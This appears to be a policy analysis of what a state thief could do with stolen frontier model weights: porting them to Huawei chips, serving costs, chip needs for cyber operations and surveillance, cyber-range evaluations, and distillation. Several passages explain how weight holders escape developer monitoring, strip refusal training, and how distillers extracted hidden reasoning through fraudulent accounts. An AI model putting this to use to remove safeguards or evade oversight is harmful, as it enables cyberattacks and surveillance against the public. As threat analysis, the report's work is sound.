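A thief that already has enough Nvidia chips could avoid using Huawei's, but Huawei now supplies most of China's new AI chips. The weights are numbers that don't depend on the chip, but the code that uses them does. For each operation, engineers write a small program called a kernel that suits the chip's memory and arithmetic units. American developers have written kernels for Nvidia's chips and for Google's and Amazon's own designs. A thief with only the weights would have to write new kernels for Huawei's chips using CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software.

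A thief would first have to work out exactly what the model calculates. The published settings for Kimi K3 show why the weights may not be enough. They include the function that each layer applies to its results, two constants in that function (4 and 25), and the rule for choosing experts, none of which is a learned weight. A Chinese laboratory could guess many such details from published research and test its guesses, but a wrong guess could make the output worse without making it obviously wrong.

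Number formats are a smaller problem. The Ascend 910C can't directly use the 8-bit floating-point numbers in which DeepSeek stores its weights, so Zuo and colleagues converted them to 8-bit integers without retraining the model. On each of 16 tests, the converted model scored no more than one point below DeepSeek's own service. Huawei's newer 950 series handles the floating-point format directly.

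Recent Chinese models have moved to Huawei's chips quickly. DeepSeek has run part of its official V4 service on Huawei chips since it released the model in April 2026, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026). When DeepSeek released its previous generation, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 also ran on chips from Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads on release day.

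The work would be harder for a stolen model than these launches suggest. According to aiproem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia*, DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Ascend chips and gave Huawei early access. A thief could get similar help by giving Huawei the stolen weights, but then more people would know about the theft.

The American chipmaker AMD's experience with V4 is probably a better guide, because DeepSeek had not prepared the model for AMD's chips. On the first day, Shan and colleagues got one or two tokens per second for each user on AMD's MI355X, too slow to be usable. AMD's engineers then replaced generic code with kernels written for the chip, and by day 26 they had increased the chip's output more than a hundredfold. They worked from the model's published code and description, which a thief would lack.

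Mistakes can also be hard to notice. One of Nvidia's serving programs used 4,096 for an internal dimension that is 7,168 in V4-Pro, the larger version of the model. The program ran without crashing but produced invalid text, and nobody noticed for about a week. Shan and colleagues then wrote a fix, which Nvidia accepted a few days later. A thief could catch errors like this by sending the same prompts to the victim's public service and comparing the answers.

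Models with unusual designs take work to support even on familiar hardware. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how K3 broke most of the assumptions in SGLang, whose developers needed help from Moonshot and Nvidia to support it. These cases suggest that an experienced Chinese team could get a stolen model running on Ascends within weeks, but might need months to match the efficiency in Huawei's published tests. This estimate is untested because there is no public case of anyone moving a closed American model to Huawei chips.

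### Shortages at Chinese developers in 2026

Chinese developers have had trouble finding enough chips to serve even their own models. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, days after it released Kimi K3, because demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly used up its capacity. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Users had also complained about speed a year earlier, when Moonshot released Kimi K2. The example model uses almost twice as many weights per token as K3, so the same chips would serve about half as many people.

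DeepSeek also lacked chips when it released V4. Invezz's *Huawei Ascend 950 chip demand surges after DeepSeek V4 launch* (2026) reports that DeepSeek expected supply to remain short until Huawei shipped its large Ascend systems in quantity in the second half of the year, and said V4-Pro might become cheaper then. Before the launch, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips, mostly to offer V4 to their own customers. The price of the Ascend 950PR rose 20% within weeks, according to The Information.

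The shortage affects some companies more than others. In the same week that Moonshot turned subscribers away, Tencent extended a free trial of its own model, which suggests it had spare capacity. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not replace what the company rents abroad for training, as relayed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the November rule cuts off those rentals, Moonshot may have to train its next model on chips it now uses to serve customers.

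American companies also ration access. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* noted in the spring that DeepSeek's competitors were already raising prices and limiting use to manage demand. A waiting list alone is therefore weak evidence about export controls. DeepSeek's statement about Huawei's deliveries is stronger evidence because DeepSeek names the missing hardware in it.

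All this matters more for a small thief than for a large one. ByteDance may have 100,000 H100-equivalents at a single site in Inner Mongolia, but it uses its chips for its own products. Moonshot would have to stop serving K3, and even then it probably could not run a larger model at the scale of the example. A state agency could order several companies to give up chips, though each additional company would make the theft harder to hide.

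### Would a public service make money?

Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. His example is Russia, which has too few chips and too little scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He allows an exception for an unreleased model that offers unusually good performance for its price, but he expects the victim would then release its best model and win the customers back.

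China has far more chips than Russia, so we should check the argument against actual costs. If an H100-equivalent costs $2 per hour, including electricity and the building, the example service would cost about $6 to $8 per million tokens written at full load, or $17 to $22 if average demand is a third of peak. These figures include reading eight prompt tokens for every token written. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI charged roughly $25 to $30 per million tokens written, plus a separate charge for prompts. A Chinese thief could therefore charge less and still cover its hardware costs, partly because it would not have to recover the cost of training.

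The victim could respond by lowering its prices, and it probably has lower running costs than the thief. Shan and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek V4-Pro on Nvidia's GB300 systems, which Chinese companies can't lawfully import, costs as little as $0.16 per million tokens written, with the same ratio of prompt to answer. DeepSeek charges about $3.48 per million. The victim could therefore cut its prices a lot before it lost money on each answer.

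Inside China, though, a thief would compete with Chinese models, including its own, rather than with the victim, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access there. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens for K3's output. If it ran the example model on the same chips, it would get only about half as many tokens and would have to charge about $29 per million to earn as much, which is close to the American price. That would work only if enough customers would pay double for better answers. Banerjee's conclusion may therefore hold for many Chinese companies, but because they have other uses for the chips, not because the victim could undercut them.

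A state might accept a loss to make foreign governments and companies depend on a Chinese service, to get the data that users send, or to take revenue from American rivals. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that withholding advanced chips weakens Chinese companies' ability to "directly serve AI to global publics". If he is right, Beijing has a reason beyond profit to fund such a service.

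Subsidies can cover a loss, but they can't quickly increase the supply of chips. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes how, during an earlier investment boom, companies and local governments bought many AI chips without the skills to use them, and some data centres then stood idle while developers lacked good computing power. A subsidised service would mostly use chips that Chinese companies already want. The government would have to decide that a stolen model was worth more than the domestic services it displaced, while the government is trying to build up the companies that provide those services.

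### How a public service could expose the theft

If a thief offered a stolen model to the public, the developer it was stolen from could test it too. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If the developer typed the phrase into a suspicious service and got that response, it would have strong evidence of theft. This works only if the developer trained in the response before the theft and the thief has not removed it through further training. Even without a secret phrase, the developer could send unusual prompts and compare the service's answers with those of its own model.

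The thief could explain some similarity between its model and the victim's by claiming that it had trained on the victim's answers. American companies already accuse Moonshot and others of doing this, so the explanation would be believable. It would be much less convincing if the thief's service gave the same response as the victim's model to a secret phrase that the victim had never used in public.

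If the theft were exposed, the harm to the thief could outweigh the revenue from the service. Banerjee points to diplomatic damage and the risk that American developers would tighten their security, making the next theft harder. An intelligence agency could value the chance to steal later models more than revenue from the current one.

The thief could also reach millions of users by publishing the weights and letting others run the model. Chinese developers partly make up for their lack of chips this way. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that open release lets foreign companies with better hardware serve Chinese models. Reputable hosts would probably refuse a model they knew was stolen, though copies would still spread. Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to publish stolen weights because doing so would harm diplomatic relations.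 Publication would also end the thief's advantage over others who lacked the model, including its Chinese competitors.

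## What could a thief do with only a few thousand chips?

A few thousand H100-equivalents would be enough to run a stolen frontier model for cyber operations, weapons research and the analysis of chosen intelligence targets at the same time. This many chips is less than 0.3% of the compute inside China, so the compute shortage that would limit a large public service hardly affects these uses. Their value depends on how much better the stolen model is than Chinese models, and on how well it works in real use rather than in tests.

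### How many chips each use needs

We assume that the example model from the previous section, with 5 trillion weights, generates 125 to 500 tokens per second on each H100, or roughly 11 to 43 million tokens a day per chip. The table applies this range to five invented workloads.

| Use | Tokens per day | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research: 1,000 engineers, 5 million tokens each | 5 billion | 120 to 460 |
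| Cyber operations: 100 attempted attacks, 100 million tokens each | 10 billion | 230 to 930 |
| Intelligence analysis: 10,000 chosen people, 1 million tokens each | 10 billion | 230 to 930 |
| Mass surveillance: 1 billion people, 10,000 tokens each | 10 trillion | 230,000 to 930,000 |
| Economy-wide deployment: 100 million workers, 500,000 tokens each | 50 trillion | 1.2 to 4.6 million |

The first three workloads together would take at most about 2,300 chips. Holding the weights alone would take at least 63 H100s, and a thief would probably want about 128 to leave room for the work itself.

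Using the stolen model for mass surveillance would take between an eighth and a half of all the compute in China. A state could reduce this by having a small model read everything and pass only the most interesting 1% to the stolen model, which would then need 2,300 to 9,300 chips. Chinese engineers already use small models for surveillance. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group distilled a security model to run on the processors inside street cameras. The same shortcut wouldn't work for deploying the stolen model across the economy if workers need its better answers.

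### Tests of AI models on simulated networks

Cyber operations are the easiest of these uses to check, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published how many tokens whole attacks take. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database.

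AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from May for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before.

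AISI then built harder networks. It designed Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, giving it stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that designing, building and securing the network took five months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. The run counts for Zero Energy below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

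| Simulated network | Model | Results published | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

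The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an unrelated fault cut short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy every time.

### From tokens to chips

AISI allowed each attempt on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. At 125 to 500 tokens per second, one H100 would need 2.3 to 9.3 days to use that many. A group of 128 H100s running constantly could therefore make 14 to 55 attempts a day.

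This estimate probably overstates the chips needed, because it treats every token as written by the model. An agent mostly rereads its earlier work and the output of its tools, which takes much less chip time per token than writing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At about $25 per million written tokens, $85 would pay for only 3.4 million of them, even if reading were free.

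The estimate also assumes that the thief runs many attacks at once, but a thief with a few thousand chips could even reserve a group of them for each attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Reserving 128 H100s for that long would use 82 chip-days, so 3,000 chips could support more than 30 such attacks a day.

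If a larger model or inefficient software made each token take ten times as much chip time as assumed here, 100 attempts a day would require 2,300 to 9,300 chips, which several Chinese companies could still supply.

Some cyber work needs even less computing power relative to its value. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, identifies the discovery of unknown software flaws as Mythos Preview's most significant advance. It notes that a single serious flaw in widely used software, such as the one found in Log4j in 2021, can put millions of systems at risk overnight. An attacker who finds such a flaw can use it against many targets without running the model again to find it.

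### What the weights offer that a customer account does not

Chinese companies have already used American models as customers, sometimes against the developers' rules, so a state could try to do the same for cyber operations. The developer's two main defenses are training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how customers use it so that it can ban those who misuse it. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's safety documentation.

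A thief running its own copy of the model would immediately escape the developer's monitoring and bans, which work only while the developer controls access. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that whoever holds the weights can often easily reverse this training. Banerjee expects attackers to do so and lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses.

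The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, because there is no public case of anyone removing the safeguards from stolen closed weights. Chinese open-weight models also offered little resistance to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the refusals did not prevent the tests. A closed developer could make its refusals harder to remove, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving the material out would be more robust, but it would be difficult for cyber skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

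An intelligence agency might value the privacy of a stolen model more than the ability to remove its refusals. When a customer asks an American model about a target, the model's developer gets a record of the target, which it could report to the US government. The developer could also close the account in the middle of an operation. With its own copy, the agency could use the model on secret documents and keep using it for as long as it had the chips.

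Theft could also give access to functions that the developer doesn't sell to ordinary customers. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI applies this label if a model meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
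- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. If OpenAI serves these testers and ordinary customers from the same weights, a thief would get the restricted functions too. If it keeps separate versions, the thief would need to steal the right one or retrain the other. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do than to what an ordinary customer could.

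Banerjee also sees some value in stealing a model before its release, but mostly if the model speeds up AI research.

### How well would this work against real targets?

Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The Last Ones has no security staff looking for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy adds automated protection on each computer, but nobody responds when it detects something. AISI also turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. A fault in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

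These weaknesses matter a lot for espionage, since an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access and expose the operation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. AISI considers its results a minimum, because bigger budgets, better software or a human directing the model could improve them.

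*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, found that Astra consistently identified and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks in evading detection, it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. A thief with Astra's weights might therefore gain much more ability to break into systems than to stay hidden in them.

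The American contractor Booz Allen tested models against a defended network, using security logs to check how far each one got. Only Claude Mythos reached full administrative control without supporting software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, and Booz Allen's ranking of the models no longer held once they had inexpensive supporting software. This weakens the case for theft, because improving such software is much easier than stealing a frontier model.

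### How much would it add to what China already has?

China already has skilled hackers, so a stolen model would partly duplicate their work. By AISI's estimate, an expert could complete two attacks like The Last Ones in a 40-hour week. A model running on a thousand H100s could attempt 760 to 3,000 a week. If it succeeded 30% to 60% of the time, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did, it would complete 230 to 1,800 a week, the same number as 110 to 900 experts.

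That would be a large gain if a shortage of experts were the main constraint, but in real operations people also have to choose targets, gain initial access, avoid detection and make use of what they steal. A state might prefer ten careful intrusions to a thousand that are easy to detect. The stolen model would probably help most with searching large amounts of code for flaws, which sets off no alarms on the target's network.

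Chinese models can also do some of this work. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in two security companies' tests of vulnerability discovery and cybersecurity investigation. A Chinese agency could run GLM-5.2 without its safeguards, so it does not need to steal a model to avoid refusals or foreign monitoring.

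The gap is larger on long attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, whereas the first version of Mythos Preview averaged twice as many steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked cyber skills or because they struggled to sustain a long task. A state with skilled operators could have them take over when a Chinese model got stuck. That would narrow the gap for a few important targets, but not for hundreds at once.

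A stolen model would therefore be most useful for problems that neither Chinese models nor Chinese experts can solve quickly, and for running many attacks with few people. That advantage would be temporary. Haigh expects open models with cyber capabilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

The same test applies to weapons research and intelligence analysis, but with less evidence. The chip estimates show only that a state would have enough chips to run the model. A weapons designer may need physical experiments more than better answers from a model, and an analyst may already be able to summarise intercepted messages well enough with a Chinese model.

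### Chinese military use of American models' outputs

The documented military interest is in distilling American models, not in stealing their weights. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. In one, members of a military unit that may belong to China's Rocket Force used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code. They found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the smaller models' summaries and GPT-3.5's.

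In another project, researchers from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They corrected the weaker answers by hand and used the results to improve their own model. Researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, distilled Anthropic's Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

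Cheung treats these papers as a minimum, since military research can take one or two years to appear and the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Secret work could well be more advanced, but the published projects are modest and mostly describe experiments or proposed uses rather than systems in service. Cheung also argues that Chinese researchers are learning to hide distillation. However, one of the papers cited for this seems to be about something else, since its title describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model.

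The papers are good evidence that institutions linked to the military want capabilities from American models, and that some of these institutions can train small models. Running a stolen model with trillions of weights would take much more engineering and probably help from a large AI company. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request for help from the Communist Party, although practical difficulties slow the military's adoption of civilian technology.

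## What do weights add for distillation that API access does not?

Stolen weights would give a Chinese developer access to an American model's full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every possible next token. An API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers, normally provides neither. In a recent comparison on small models, using token probabilities raised scores by about three points at most and sometimes lowered them. Anthropic estimates that Chinese developers have also collected roughly 200 million exchanges with its models through unauthorized accounts. Running a stolen model as a teacher would take few chips, but training the student model would take far more.

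### Forms of distillation, by the access they need

The simplest form of distillation needs only a customer account. A developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token, a method called supervised fine-tuning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a developer can also use an API to have the American model remove errors from training data or judge a student's answers during reinforcement learning. Almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language. A brief also titled *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of American AI developers, warns that users can also ask a model to explain how it grades and then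 train a student on the explanation. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

Reasoning traces are the text a model writes before its answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace shows the approaches the model tried, the mistakes it made and how it corrected them. A student model trained on traces can imitate the method as well as the result. Developers of closed models usually hide the traces or show customers only a summary.

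Token probabilities hold more information about each step. The student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, including those the teacher did not write. Let P(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and Q(v) the student's. At one position in the text, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

Loss = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that the text so far is "The experiment" and that the vocabulary has only three tokens:

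| Next token | Teacher, P | Student, Q | P × ln(P/Q) | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worked | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.392 | +0.3 |
| failed | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 | −0.1 |
| stopped | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 | −0.2 |

The loss is 0.201. A training step changes the student's raw score for each token in proportion to P − Q, so the score for "worked" rises, and the score for "stopped" falls more than the score for "failed".

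With text alone, the student learns only from the one token that the teacher wrote. If that token is "worked", the step raises "worked" by 0.6 and lowers the other two by 0.3 each, although the teacher gives "failed" twice the probability of "stopped". One time in ten the teacher writes "stopped", and the step pushes the student the wrong way. Over many samples the steps average out to the figures in the last column. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) makes the same point in general, treating supervised fine-tuning as distillation with sampled tokens. Access to the probabilities therefore gives the student the same target with less noise. A developer with enough text could partly make up for not having the probabilities, but it would have to use more of its own computing power for training.

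Both methods have a weakness when the teacher writes the training text, because the student learns to continue the teacher's passages but in use has to continue its own, including its mistakes. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how these mistakes build up over long chains of reasoning.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher score every token in them. In the example, "stopped" would score ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10, and training would make the student less likely to write it. "Worked" would score +0.56. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, which are easy to get with the weights but usually impossible to get through an API. The developer also has to keep generating new attempts from the student, many of them poor early in training.

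A thief who copied only a model's final weights could not use one newer distillation method, which also requires a checkpoint from before the model was trained in reasoning. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) scored students by the difference between the finished teacher and this earlier checkpoint. They report that the method consistently beat ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics, science and programming.

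### Experiments that compare the forms

*Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the main forms of distillation on the same four student models, which have between 0.6 and 4 billion weights, using 2,400 mathematics problems for each pair of teacher and student. One teacher was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that splits text into tokens the same way as the students. Another was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, available only through an API. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on three mathematics competitions.

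| Student | Before training | Qwen3-32B, traces | Qwen3-32B, token probabilities | GPT-5.6 Luna, answers | GPT-5.6 Luna, grading | GPT-5.6 Luna, bridged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 44.4 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.8 | 30.0 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 | 2.8 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

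With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, training on token probabilities worked better than training on traces for three of the four students, by 1.4 to 8.6 points. Much of that advantage came from the traces making these students worse than they were before training. Training on Luna's answers hurt the smallest student even more. Those answers averaged 247 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for Qwen3-32B's traces, and students that imitated them began to write much shorter solutions.

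Better use of the API recovered most of what the missing probabilities might have added. When Luna wrote a marking scheme for each problem and graded the students' attempts, the students averaged 38.3 across the four models, close to the 38.6 they reached with Qwen3-32B's probabilities. In the team's own bridged method, a copy of the student reads the teacher's answer and then scores the student's attempts token by token, so the external teacher only has to supply text. Students taught this way did better, averaging 40.2 with Luna's short answers and 40.5 with Qwen3-32B's full traces.

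These results are evidence against a large advantage from weights, but the experiment only roughly approximates a theft. The two teachers differ in quality as well as access, so Luna may have made up for its short answers by being better at mathematics. The tests are also small. Each average comes from 360 attempts, so one percentage point is only about four attempts. A Chinese developer would also be training a student hundreds of times larger, on long programming tasks as well as mathematics.

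A comparison by OpenAI comes closer to this case. OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained student, according to its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. One learned from what customers see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After both students also had reinforcement learning, that student was ahead only at the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

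This mixed result is informative because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its hidden reasoning is worth protecting. Reinforcement learning, which Chinese developers already use, seems to remove part of the benefit of exact traces.

### When teacher and student use different tokens

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. One model's tokenizer might keep "unbelievable" whole, while another's splits it into "un", "believ" and "able". The first model then gives one probability for the word and the second gives three, so the loss above can't compare them directly. Training on text avoids this problem, because the student's own tokenizer can split the text again.

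When the teacher and student use different tokenizers, engineers can match up their tokens and convert the probabilities, but this doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues tried it with Nemotron-3 as the teacher. Of the four students, the smallest gained 3.4 points, the two largest gained 0.5 and 0.6, and the other lost 0.8.

A thief would probably face this problem, since its existing models would rarely share a tokenizer with the stolen one. It could build its next model around the stolen tokenizer, but would then have to pre-train that model from scratch. If it later released the model openly, a tokenizer that the American company had never published would also be evidence of the theft.

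Distillation during pre-training may not require a frontier teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that stronger teachers do not always produce better students and that a weak teacher can help a stronger student. A Chinese developer that wants token probabilities for pre-training can therefore get them from its own model or an open-weight one, using the same tokenizer for teacher and student.

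### What Chinese developers already get through APIs

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic's September report attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. At the peak, Alibaba's operators sent almost 3 million requests a day.

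*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their own warning that month. The agencies believe that six Chinese companies have been distilling American models for almost two years, according to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*. Moonshot has denied that it used distillation to make Kimi K3. Outsiders can't check most of the counts because only the American companies have the account records. Those companies would also benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

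If the counts are even roughly right, Chinese developers do not lack text to train on. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the entire supervised fine-tuning dataset for DeepSeek-R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens.

It is much less clear how far this text has improved Chinese models. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to run campaigns on this scale if they didn't work, but it concedes that measuring the effect properly would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with the rest of the training data and don't always improve the result. A thief who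 used stolen weights as a teacher would have the same problem.

As of July 2026, the campaigns still seemed to have obtained only what any customer can see. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj (2026) found no evidence that distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, records of agents' work or token probabilities. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had one of China's best models even though it accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February.

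Later disclosures have made the part about reasoning out of date. Anthropic now alleges that Alibaba got Claude to write out its internal reasoning and used the results to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models. It also says Moonshot recovered full reasoning traces, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI found a similar effort in July, centred on people associated with Moonshot. It logged 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on two days, but said the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

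Independent evidence is weaker. In August, academic and industry researchers showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They then gave open-weight models the first few words of some recovered traces. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that, for certain prompts, Kimi K3 continued the traces much as the American models had, while a DeepSeek model's continuations did not resemble Claude's. The researchers cautioned that the similarity "cannot causally establish distillation".

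The security firm Xint found a second flaw that exposed raw reasoning from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, three days before Xint published, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI's earlier fixes had therefore left a gap. Xint did not report training a model on the text, and there is no public evidence that a Chinese developer used the flaw.

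None of these disclosures involves token probabilities, so that part of Sokhansanj's claim still holds. The evidence on agents' records is mixed. When running the larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's programming tool Codex now encrypts the instructions a main agent passes to its helpers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. OpenAI has not said whether it did this to prevent distillation or to protect privacy. A thief with the weights could run its own agents and read every message between them.

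### Whose chips do the work?

When a Chinese company distills through an API, the teacher model runs on American chips. CNAS argues that this frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other uses. A company that stole the weights would lose that benefit because it would have to run the teacher itself.

Generating the exchanges would take little compute compared with a large training run, as the table shows. The comparison assumes that each exchange contains 5,000 tokens, that the training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the teacher is the 5-trillion-weight example model, which takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

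| Work | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the training run's FLOP | H100-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 16 million exchanges | 80 billion | 3.2 × 10²² | 0.006% | 1,900 to 7,400 |
| Writing 151 million exchanges | 755 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 0.06% | 17,000 to 70,000 |
| Scoring 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% | 116,000 |
| The training run itself | | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 14.5 million |

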